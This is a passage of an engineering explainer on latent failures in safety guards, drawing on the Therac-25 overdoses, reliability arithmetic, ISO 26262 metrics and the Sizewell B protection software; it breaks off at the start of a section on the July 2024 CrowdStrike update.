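# Latent Failures in Safety Guards and How to Find Them Before and During Deployment

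## What makes a guard's failure latent

A safety guard is a component meant to detect or stop a hazardous event that something else has caused. Examples include boiler relief valves, fire alarms, the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors and the filters that AI companies place between a language model and its users. Most of the time, a guard has nothing to detect or stop. When there is no fire, a broken alarm is as quiet as a working one, so the fault can go unnoticed for years. Engineers call this kind of failure latent. Aviation, the car industry, nuclear power and computing have each developed ways to look for latent failures in time to repair them.

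### A check that the software skipped

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They traced the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, to the exact guard logic that had failed.

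The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the equipment for each into the beam's path. In a third position, "field light", the turntable put a mirror there instead, so that a lamp could show the operator where the beam would fall on the patient. Nothing in that position reduced the beam to a safe strength, so the machine had to be kept from firing. Makers of such machines had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks for this, but AECL, which made the Therac-25, relied on software for much of it.

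While the operator set up a patient, a routine named Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. If Class3 held anything other than zero, a second routine checked the position of the upper collimator, the beam-shaping assembly that turns with the turntable. Zero meant that all settings were consistent, so the routine skipped the check. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 reset it to zero. As a result, the software skipped the collimator check on every 256th pass.

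On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima gave the "set" command during such a pass, while the turntable was still in the field-light position. The beam came on at full energy. The console showed no dose and the machine paused, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The prescription was for 86 rads, but AECL's measurements suggested that the patient had received 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April of complications related to the overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine afterwards, found nothing wrong and could not reproduce the failure. They discovered the overflow only when they examined the software. The repair was a small change that sets Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

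Leveson and Turner class the fault as a race condition, an error that depends on the relative timing of tasks that run concurrently. An NYU course handout (2026) reduces the logic to one loop in a single thread, and the fault remains. The handout's account is more accurate, because the only random part of the overflow was the timing of the operator's input.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch it. If a tester gives the set command at a random point in the count, the chance of hitting the skipped pass is 1 in 256. After *n* independent runs, the chance of having hit it at least once is 1 − (255/256)^*n*, which reaches 95% only at *n* = 766. (Reactor engineers use the same formula in reverse to work out how many failure-free tests a reliability claim needs.) The runs also have to be independent. A script that powers up the machine and gives the command after the same number of passes every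 time tests only one count, so it can run for years without finding the fault.

A hit reveals the fault only if the collimator is also wrong in that run. If the turntable is in the right place, the software skips a check that would have passed anyway, and the treatment proceeds correctly. If the collimator is wrong in one run out of ten, the 95% mark moves to nearly 7,700 runs. Siemens says in a white paper on chip design that testing a safety mechanism requires injecting one fault that should trigger it and a second fault inside it. AECL did not test its software this way. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when pressed, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

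### Demands, exposure and two kinds of coverage

A *demand* is an occasion on which a guard should act. The collimator check faced a demand whenever the operator gave the set command with the turntable out of position. A *latent fault* is a fault in a guard that shows no sign until a demand arises or someone tests for it. A guard's *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that it fails to act when a demand arises. For the overflow, this was about 1/256, or 0.004, if operators press the button at moments unrelated to the count.

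*Exposure time* runs from the appearance of a latent fault to its discovery. Clinics had used the Therac-25 since 1983, so if the counter was in the code from the first installations, the exposure time was about four years. The fault might have been found sooner, but a guard that fails on demand does not always leave evidence pointing to the guard. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose that AECL could not reproduce either. The company suspected a faulty microswitch, changed the switch logic and claimed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude". After the Yakima accident, Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the Hamilton accident was probably the same failure. If he was right, a demand had already exposed the fault eighteen months earlier, and people misread the evidence.

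Definitions of "latent" vary between industries. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the US aviation regulator's rule for large airplanes, calls a failure latent if nobody detects it and no signal announces it when it occurs. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary for car electronics, adds a time limit and calls a fault latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set interval. If a relay breaks mid-journey and fails its test at the next start, the failure is latent under the aviation definition but may not be under the automotive one. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA text, distinguishes a dormant fault, which has not yet produced any wrong state, from a latent error, which is a wrong state that is present but undetected. The overflow in the Therac counter was a dormant fault for 255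 passes. On the 256th it produced a wrong state, which was a latent error because nobody could have noticed it with the turntable in place.

The term "coverage" is more confusing. Butler devotes a section to warning readers off the word, and the warning makes sense for guards because the word can mean two different things. *Guard coverage* is the share of hazardous events that the guard stops. *Test coverage* is the share of the guard's own possible faults that a given test would reveal.

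*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) analyzes an electric power steering system that has both guard coverage and test coverage. A fault in the circuit that drives the steering motor can make the motor turn the wheels without a command. A guard compares the current in the motor with the current the controller commanded, and if they don't match, it opens a relay to cut the power. This comparison catches an estimated 90% of the driver circuit's faults, which is the guard coverage. Each time the car starts, a separate routine switches the relay on and off to check that it still moves. The share of relay faults this routine reveals is the test coverage. Car engineers call both "diagnostic coverage", but one can be high while the other is low. The driver circuit fails dangerously at an estimated rate of 28 FIT (failures per billion hours), and the guard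 misses a tenth of that, 2.8 FIT, no matter how well the relay works or how often the car tests it.

### Where the fault comes from and where it sits

Some latent faults come from parts that break, such as a relay contact that welds shut, a sensor wire that snaps, or a memory cell that sticks. These faults appear at some point in the life of one unit. Engineers describe them with a rate per hour, and replacing the part fixes the fault.

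A design fault is present in every copy from the first day. The Class3 counter could not wear out, and a replacement computer running the same program would have failed on the same pass. The usual engineering remedy is to install two of everything, but Microchip's glossary says that both copies would misbehave in the same way.

Third, a guard can become inadequate without changing, because the system it watches has changed. This can happen when a company updates an AI model but keeps the old monitor. Something similar happened with the Therac machines. The Therac-20 contained the same data-entry error that led to two fatal Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Nobody noticed the error in the Therac-20 because its independent hardware interlocks prevented any injury. AECL reused some of the older routines in the Therac-25 but left out most of those interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that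 safety is a property of the system in which software runs, and that safe use of code in one system does not show it will be safe in another.

A latent fault in a guard must lie somewhere on the path from input to decision to action, and the Therac-25 had design faults at all three stages. The ion chambers that measured the dose were at the input. An unspread electron beam saturated them and made them read low, so a severe overdose registered as an underdose. The counter was at the decision stage. At the action stage, the machine only paused after many malfunctions, and the operator could resume treatment with one key up to five times in succession. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators had learned to press the key.

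Broken hardware and loss of fit can both cause failures at the same places. In the steering system, the broken part might be the current sensor, the microcontroller that does the comparison, or the relay. With loss of fit, the watched system might start sending messages in a format that the guard does not read, its normal behaviour might drift across a threshold tuned years ago, or the alarm might still ring in an office that the company has closed.

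Many convenient tests skip part of the path from the guard's sensor to its relay. For example, an engineer who feeds recorded sensor values into the decision logic and checks the output can cover 100% of the logic without testing the sensor or the relay.

### The second fault, and tests that run before it

A latent fault does no harm by itself. In the steering example, the relay assembly fails first and the driver does not notice. When the motor circuit fails later, nothing cuts the power. If the motor circuit fails first, the guard opens the relay and the car loses its steering assistance, a nuisance that sends it to a workshop. So the danger of a pair of faults depends heavily on how long the guard's fault can persist before the other occurs.

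The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged in 2024 that its regulations did not prevent the certification of an airplane in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Its new rule requires applicants to limit the likelihood of a catastrophic pair of failures if either could stay latent for more than one flight. It also requires manufacturers to list in the airplane's airworthiness limitations the maintenance tasks that their safety assessments show to be necessary. Before the rule, inspecting for significant latent failures was industry practice but not mandatory.

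Such an inspection is a *proof test*, in which somebody operates the guard at fixed intervals and repairs whatever has failed. The best proof tests run the full path, with real smoke under the detector or real pressure on the valve. They cost money and often take the guard out of service, so they tend to happen monthly or yearly.

A *built-in test* is one that the equipment runs on itself, as the steering system does with its relay at each start. Built-in tests take little effort, so they can run every hour or every second, but they often share parts with the guard. If one microcontroller runs both the current comparison and the relay test, a fault in it can disable both. An outside monitor partly solves this problem. It is usually a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the system when the system's periodic signals stop. Butler notes that the most important issue is then how to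 protect the system from failures in the watchdog. In practice, this chain of checks on checks is short. According to Siemens, the car industry's safety standard requires tests of at most two simultaneous faults unless the architecture gives a reason for more.

*Scrubbing* is a routine that keeps errors from accumulating in computer memory. A background process reads every word in turn, corrects any single flipped bit and writes the clean word back. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, analyses a memory buffer that stores seven check bits next to every 32 bits of data. A common code of that size can correct one flipped bit in a word but can only detect two. A single flipped bit in a word that no program reads is invisible and harmless, but if a second bit in the same word flips, the code can no longer repair the damage. The term "scrubbing" is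 now also used more loosely for any routine search for latent faults followed by repair.

Grosse and colleagues also found, in a second circuit, that detecting latent faults depends heavily on which of a guard's signals are monitored. The circuit was a decoder in a general-purpose microcontroller, with one output for double errors and another for single errors, which it can correct by itself. When the analysis counted only the double-error signal, it detected 40% of the potentially latent faults in the decoder's reporting logic and 15.7% of those in the part that handles the data. Including the single-error signal raised these figures to 89.5% and 47.7%. The single-error signal isn't needed to protect the data, since the decoder has already corrected the word, but a guard that reports the small errors it corrects gives regular evidence that it still works. The Therac-20's interlocks apparently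 kept no such record, which might have led somebody to investigate why they were needed so often.

### How much of the time a guard is broken

The effect of a test schedule follows from a short derivation. Let a guard develop faults at a constant rate λ per hour, and let a test every *T* hours find any fault and lead to immediate repair. Just after a test the guard works. At *t* hours after the test, the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which for small values is close to λ*t*. The chance climbs almost in a straight line from zero to λ*T*, and then the next test brings it back to zero. The average height of such a ramp is half its peak:

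mean unavailability ≈ λ*T* / 2

On average, a fault starts halfway through the interval *T* between two tests, and so lasts for *T*/2. If demands arrive independently of the test schedule, the guard's mean unavailability is also its probability of failure on demand.

The same formula applies to memory scrubbing. If stray bit flips hit a word at rate *r* and the memory is scrubbed at intervals of *T*, the word carries a single error for a fraction *rT*/2 of the time. Second flips also arrive at rate *r*, so uncorrectable double errors occur at a rate of about *r*²*T*/2, and scrubbing twice as often halves that rate.

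Real tests miss things, and then the formula splits in two. Take a guard with a fault rate of 0.00001 per hour (one fault in about eleven years), a monthly test of 730 hours' interval, a test coverage of 90% and a service life of ten years, or 87,600 hours. The faults that the test can see arise at a rate of 0.000009 per hour and last half a month on average:

0.000009 × 730 / 2 ≈ 0.0033

The remaining tenth arise at only 0.000001 per hour, but no monthly test ever finds them. For them the interval between effective tests is the whole life of the guard:

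0.000001 × 87,600 / 2 ≈ 0.044

Thus 10% of the faults account for more than 90% of the guard's downtime. The linear approximation slightly overestimates downtime over ten years; the exact expression gives 0.043. With one demand a year, a total of 0.047 means that the guard fails to respond to a demand about once every 21 years.

The split also tells a maintenance manager where to spend money, and more frequent testing turns out to be nearly the worst choice:

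| Change to the schedule | Faults the test sees | Faults it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: monthly test, 90% coverage | 0.0033 | 0.0438 | 0.047 |
| Weekly test, 90% coverage | 0.0008 | 0.0438 | 0.045 |
| Monthly test, 90% coverage, new guard after five years | 0.0033 | 0.0219 | 0.025 |
| Monthly test, 99% coverage | 0.0036 | 0.0044 | 0.008 |

Running four times as many tests cuts the total by about 5%, while using a test with better coverage cuts it by more than four fifths. However, coverage is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because whoever estimates it has to list the faults the test would miss, and that list leaves out the faults nobody has thought of.

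How much a latent failure matters depends on how often demands come. In the steering system they are very rare, because each demand is itself a hardware fault. The driver failures that the guard can catch occur at about 25 FIT. If the relay fails at 100 FIT and nobody tests it during the car's 9,500 hours of use, its unavailability is about 0.0005. The dangerous pair then contributes about 0.012 FIT, far less than the 2.8 FIT that the comparison misses. By contrast, a filter on internet traffic can meet demands every minute, and an unavailability of 0.047 then lets through nearly one hazardous event in twenty.

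### The latent fault metric, and what it leaves out

The car industry has turned these ideas into a number that designers must report. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, sorts safety requirements into four integrity levels, from ASIL A (the least demanding) to ASIL D. It asks first for a single-point fault metric, which penalises hardware faults that lead straight to danger. As *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out, that metric counts a fault as harmless if it needs a second fault to do damage, and this is probably why the standard has another one. The latent fault metric (LFM) is

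LFM = 1 − Σ λ(latent) / Σ (λ − λ(single-point) − λ(residual))

with the sums taken over all safety-related hardware. Here λ is the total fault rate of a part, λ(single-point) the rate of dangerous faults that no guard covers, λ(residual) the rate of those that slip past a guard, and λ(latent) the rate of faults that need a partner to do harm and that neither a test nor the driver discovers in time. If a design has 1,000 FIT in total, of which 20 are single-point or residual, and 98 of the other 980 are latent, its LFM is 90%. The standard's targets are at least 60% for ASIL B, 80% for ASIL C and 90% for ASIL D, with none for ASIL A. Systems Synapse, a blog that lists the same figures for B and C, prints a different denominator, from which it subtracts the safe faults, so it is worth asking which version stands behind a quoted score.

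Because the LFM is a ratio, it can improve while the guard stays the same. Grosse and colleagues calculated an LFM of 76.62% for their buffer with 16 entries, enough for ASIL B but not ASIL C. When they enlarged the buffer to 1,024 entries without changing its error-correcting logic, the LFM rose to 87.45% because the larger memory added many well-protected faults to the denominator. If, as they estimate, a tenth of the memory's protected faults stay latent, the number of latent faults in the memory rose from about 1,000 to about 61,000.

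A more serious limit is that the λs are rates of random hardware failure, which engineers take from handbooks and field data on components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles (2018)* explains that the hardware analysis assumes faults occur infrequently and at random. A design fault has no such rate. It is present from the first hour, and whether it does harm depends on the inputs. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* warns that probabilistic methods cannot model failures in deterministic software, and that an analyst who relies on these methods may overlook such failures. ISO 26262 addresses design faults mainly through requirements on the development process.

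AECL made this mistake. Its March 1983 safety analysis gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, on the stated assumption that testing had reduced programming errors and that any remaining ones were outside the analysis. An LFM for the Therac-25's computer would also have missed programming errors. Repairing the overflowing counter in the program would not have changed the score, because the repair would not have changed how the hardware behaved.

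The same holds for guards that learn their rule from examples, such as the classifiers that screen text for AI companies. When such a classifier passes a dangerous request because its training data contained nothing similar, the processor has still computed correctly. Every copy of the classifier will pass the same request whenever it arrives, so a failure rate per hour doesn't describe the fault. The relevant measure is the share of real demands on which the guard fails, and estimating it requires knowing or guessing what those demands will look like.

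## Reactor protection software and the number of tests a claim needs

The most direct way to estimate how often a program fails on demand is to give it many realistic demands and count the failures. In the early 1990s, engineers planned to do this on a large scale for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England that relies on computers to shut down its reactor. Simple arithmetic limits what anyone can claim from such tests alone.

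### A complicated system with a simple backup

The station's primary protection system monitors plant conditions such as neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power. When conditions reach a safety limit, the system trips the reactor (shuts it down) and starts the emergency safeguards. Westinghouse designed it as four identical channels, physically and electrically separate, and it acts when two of the four indicate that a limit has been reached. This voting protects against a broken processor in one channel but not against a design fault in the software, because all four channels run the same software.

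Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put that software at about 100,000 lines. Besides tripping the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts, and these routine checks added code that could contain hidden design faults. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program of this size was free of faults, and the requirement was instead a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.001.

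The secondary protection system contains no software. Either system can shut down the reactor alone, so when both cover an event, protection fails only if both systems fail. But the secondary system covers fewer events. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, describes the primary system as protection against all faults and the secondary as protection against "the less unlikely faults". The software therefore had no backup for the rarest accidents. The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that some of the government's nuclear safety advisers worried about this gap and about undetected design faults in the software. The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had also asked the station's owner, Nuclear Electric, to consider extending the backup. Nuclear Electric denied that the backup was inadequate.

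### 250 person-years of checking

According to Hansard (1990), the inspectorate would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until it had approved the safety case for the complete protection system. It wanted evidence of excellent production and of independent assessment. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System Software* (Ward, 1993) describes five independent assessments, which were expected to take about 250 person-years in total, as much effort as Westinghouse had put into its own development and verification.

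One contractor reviewed all the specifications and source code by hand. Nuclear Electric's engineers checked that the design included every essential function. They also compared the program in the machine's memory chips with the source code, in case the compiler had introduced errors. Ward's employer, TA Consultancy Services, checked the source code against its specifications with MALPAS, an analysis tool the company sold. Rolls-Royce and Associates was to run about 55,000 randomly generated tests on one of the four channels.

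MALPAS works out the mathematical relation between a procedure's inputs and outputs along every path through the code. Analysts translated Westinghouse's English specifications into formal conditions, and the tool reported any inputs for which the code and conditions disagreed. By April 1993, with 55% of the software analysed, the team had raised just under 2,000 comments, about one for every 30 lines. Of these, 52% needed no action, 40% led to a change in the specification and 8% to a non-critical change in the code. None required a code change to prevent a potential malfunction of the protection system. These results are good evidence that the code met its specifications. But the specifications needed five times as many corrections as the code, and code can match a specification that is itself wrong. The analysts also left some questions about timing and interaction with hardware to tests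 that ran the software.

Ward gives the requirement for the primary system as 0.0001, ten times stricter than the figure in later accounts. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for the government's nuclear safety advisers, gives 0.001 for the computers and 0.0001 for the hardwired backup. The most likely explanation is that the parties relaxed the first figure during licensing. The station went into operation, so the inspectorate evidently accepted a case that claimed only 0.001 for the computers.

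### From failure-free tests to a claim

Suppose that a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and that the demands are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 99% confidence that the true probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough tests that a system as bad as *p* would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *n* gives

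*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p* this is close to 4.6/*p* at 99% confidence and 3/*p* at 95%. The test rig for the Sizewell system took about five minutes per test on average, as Littlewood and colleagues note, so the formula also gives a schedule:

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence | Time at five minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
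| 0.01 | 459 | 38 hours |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 0.00001 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |
| 0.000001 | 4,605,168 | 44 years |

The 55,000 tests planned for Sizewell are more than enough for a claim of 0.0001 and twelve times what a claim of 0.001 needs. Running them on one channel makes sense for the decision logic, which is identical in all four. But the tester then has to simulate the other three, so the tests could miss a fault in how real channels communicate.

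A guard will pass such a test reliably only if it is much better than the claim requires. A system with a true failure probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 limit, still has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 tests.

### What one failure does

The 99% in the formula describes how rarely a bad system would pass the tests, not the probability that the system is good enough. To get that probability, an assessor has to start with a prior, a distribution of what they believed about *p* before the tests, and update it with the results.

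The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). After *n* tests with *r* failures, the updated distribution is again a beta, with *a* + *r* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *r* in place of *b*. If the assessor starts with *a* = *b* = 1, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, then after *n* failure-free tests the probability that *p* lies below a target *p*₀ is

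1 − (1 − *p*₀)^(*n*+1)

For a target of 0.001 and 99% probability, this takes 4,602 tests, one fewer than the classical formula. The two numbers are close because the prior is flat. An assessor who begins with a worse opinion of the software needs more tests.

If one of the 4,602 tests fails, the probability that the system meets its target, assuming the flat prior, drops from 99% to about 94%. Getting back to 99% takes roughly 2,030 further tests without another failure, or about 6,640 in all.

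That calculation assumes that nobody changes the program, but people will probably repair a known fault in a reactor's shutdown system. The repaired program is a different program, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that the effect of a change is much harder to predict in software than in conventional equipment. The cautious course is to discard the earlier successes and restart the count at zero. The failed rounds of testing still belong in the record, because repeated rounds make a lucky pass more likely. If each repair leaves the failure probability at 0.001, each new round of 4,603 tests has a 1% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten rounds passes is nearly 10%.

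### Three assumptions behind the number

The formula holds only if the tests follow the guard's *operational profile*, which is the set of situations it will face in use and how often each occurs. Testers have to sample because they can't test every possible input. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with 50 sensors, each with 100 possible readings. It has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and testing them all at one per second would take more than 10⁹² years. The result therefore depends on which inputs the simulator draws and how often.

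If one kind of accident makes up 1% of real demands and the software fails on a fifth of those, its true failure probability is 0.002, twice the limit. But if the simulator produces this kind of accident only once in 10,000 tests, the software has a 91% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. The study group says that engineers understand a reactor's possible demands and their frequencies fairly well, but understand the limits of what can happen less well. Its example is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software came from Ariane 4 and was not designed for the conditions it met during launch. Once a guard is in use, audit samples of real cases can correct a mistaken profile, but reactor trips are too rare to provide many cases.

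The tests must also be independent. If a tester builds 4,600 tests from 20 small variations on each of 230 accident scenarios, and all variations of a scenario succeed or fail together, the tests provide only 230 independent pieces of evidence. Confidence in a failure probability below 0.001 is then about 21%, not 99%. Restarting the system before each test removes one source of dependence, but it can hide faults that take time to develop. A protection system may run for months before a demand, and a test that begins just after a restart will not reveal a counter that overflows in the tenth week.

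Finally, testers need an *oracle*, a means of deciding whether each response was right. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the same claim needs about 9,200 tests. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal them. This is the more likely problem, because testers tend to derive the oracle from the same specification that the programmers used, so an error in the specification makes the wrong response look right. An oracle can also reject correct responses. If it rejects one in a thousand, it will produce four or five false failures in 4,603 tests, and engineers who have dismissed those may be tempted to dismiss a real failure.

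Littlewood and Rushby require the assessor to include doubts about the profile and the oracle in the final figure. If the formula gives 99% confidence, but the assessor is 95% sure that its assumptions hold and places no confidence in the claim if they fail, the final figure is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. More testing can raise that to 95% at most.

Testers can find faults with far fewer runs by deliberately searching for rare failures, as in the testing of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. But those runs do not count towards *n* because they do not follow the operational profile.

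### Why tests cannot support the highest claims

Aircraft makers face much stricter figures than 0.001. Littlewood and Rushby explain a common one. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

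Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence takes 4.6 billion test hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one test rig. A thousand rigs running in parallel would need about five centuries. The test would take about 460 times as many hours as the fleet will ever fly.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers repair faults, also need too much testing at these levels. Having separate teams write several versions of a program, and letting the versions vote, does not avoid the problem either, because the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments cannot establish that independence at the required level.

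Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise concluded that the required reliability is often higher than anyone can demonstrate. Bayesian arithmetic does not help much either. With the flat prior, after *n* failure-free demands, the chance of no failures in the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For *m* = *n* + 1, this is one half. A long failure-free record therefore gives only about even odds of another equally long one, unless the assessor has some other reason to trust the system.

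Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point to aircraft software that has run for years on hundreds of aircraft without failing. But a regulator has to decide whether to approve software before that evidence exists.

### A backup that may be perfect

The failure probabilities claimed for Sizewell's two protection systems, 0.001 and 0.0001, can be multiplied to give 10⁻⁷ only if the systems fail independently. The study group called extremely high reliability claims "not believable" when they rest on complete independence between diverse software systems. Sizewell's backup is hardwired, which helps, but it can still share causes of failure with the computers. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that the assigned rates of common-mode failure (one cause disabling several parts at once) limited the claims for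 the two systems, not random breakdowns.

Design faults can also make programs fail together when they share no component, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on a tenth of the hardest 1% of demands and on nothing else, so each has a failure probability of 0.001. If they fail independently on hard demands, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 of those, or 0.0001 of all demands. That is a hundred times the 0.000001 obtained by multiplying their overall failure probabilities.

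Littlewood and Rushby propose a way around this for backups that are simple enough. They ask how likely the backup is to be "perfect", meaning free of any design fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. A formal proof and a clean test record might justify a high probability of perfection for a backup with a few simple functions, but could not for a program of 100,000 lines.

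Call the main system A and the backup B. The pair fails only if both fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike, so knowing that it is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular one. If the two probabilities are known, they can therefore be multiplied:

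P(both fail) ≤ *p*(A fails) × *p*(B imperfect)

With 0.001 for A and 0.01 for B, the bound is 0.00001, or 10⁻⁵. In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and a doubt about one can spread to the other. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the designers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance *C* for such common causes and set it at 10⁻⁵, a figure they base on the limits that UK nuclear assessors already place on claims. The total is

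10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

Demonstrating the same figure with 99% confidence by testing the pair directly would take about 230,000 failure-free tests, or more than two years at Sizewell's pace.

### How much the bound depends on judgement

The weakest number is the 0.01, which means that of a hundred backups built and checked with this much care, at most one contains any critical design fault. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities, and say that they chose a deliberately cautious value. Tests can't establish this number. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a backup is perfect or has one fault that appears once in a million demands. After 4,603 successful tests, the odds have hardly changed, because the faulty version would pass them all 99.5% of the time. The case for perfection has to come mostly from the simplicity of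 the design and from proof. A single failure in the final assessment disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby then require the backup to be completely replaced.

The allowance for common causes matters just as much. It already makes up half of the total, and if it were 10⁻⁴, the total could not fall below 10⁻⁴ however good the backup was. Littlewood and Rushby describe how such a cause arose on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one classed as healthier was in command. Both had known faults, and the fault in the "healthier" one stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. Two engines ran out of fuel on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks still held plenty. A separate fuel monitor could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was programmed to discard it unless both fuel computers had failed.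 The designers' mistaken idea of a healthy computer had disabled both the fuel control and the warning. Proving that each component met its specification would not have helped, because the mistake was in the specifications.

The bound also assumes that B covers every demand, but at Sizewell it does not cover the rarest faults. If B did not cover 1% of demands, only the computers would protect against them, which would add 0.01 × 0.001, or another 10⁻⁵, to the bound.

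Even a perfectly designed guard can have hardware failures. Littlewood and Rushby leave these out of the calculation, on the grounds that engineers understand them better and that they are comparatively small. But their size depends on the test schedule. In the earlier worked example, the guard with monthly tests of 90% coverage was out of action 4.7% of the time. A backup like that would fail to help on up to 0.01 + 0.047 = 0.057 of the occasions when A failed, and the total would rise from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to nearly 7 × 10⁻⁵. Over most of that range, better proof tests of the hardware would improve the system more than a stronger proof that the design is correct.

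The argument works only for guards simple enough to analyse completely, which excludes learned classifiers. The 1998 study group had advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate.

### Later replies

*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) covers the case where an assessor's doubts about the two channels are related. Its rule, which Littlewood and Rushby quote from an early version, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 0.0001, can be at least 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts need not be independent, because the chance that at least one of two claims is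 wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. But the rule sets no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases. If the system always failed in those, its overall probability of failure would be about 0.15, so a risk calculation cannot use the 10⁻⁸ figure alone.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the requirement for a perfect backup to a "quasi-perfect" one, whose failure probability is tiny but need not be zero. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* addresses the lack of evidence for figures like 0.01 by using the operating records of earlier, similar systems. This gives the number a basis beyond the assessor's judgment, provided that the new backup does resemble the old ones. Engineers can misjudge this resemblance, as they did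 before the Ariane loss.

Testing is still used to help justify the safety of reactor protection software. In March 2024, the UK's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), inspected functional tests of the protection system for Hinkley Point C, a new power station, at a test facility in Erlangen, Germany. ONR (2024) describes the system as large, complex and software-based, and says that testing plays a significant role in its safety justification.

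## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the validator that passed it

Statistical testing suits a reactor's protection software because engineers rarely change it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, updates the rules in its security monitor 10 to 12 times a day, so it cannot test each version for 16 days. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike's guard against bad updates, a program that checked every rule file before release, had passed the faulty file.

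### Rules delivered as data

CrowdStrike's monitor, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe the whole machine and is harder for attackers to disable. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary application usually stops only that application.

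According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), engineers write detection rules as data so the company can respond to a new attack without changing the sensor's code. Every rule follows a format built into that code. The format lists the inputs a rule can examine, and the rule gives a pattern for each input. When a relevant event occurs, the sensor collects the inputs, and a component called the interpreter compares them with the patterns. A wildcard pattern matches anything, so the interpreter doesn't need to read the corresponding input.

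Before release, a program called the Content Validator checks each file against the written definition of its format. The validator guards the monitor, and a demand on it occurs whenever an engineer submits a file that would make the sensor malfunction.

### Twenty-one inputs declared, twenty supplied

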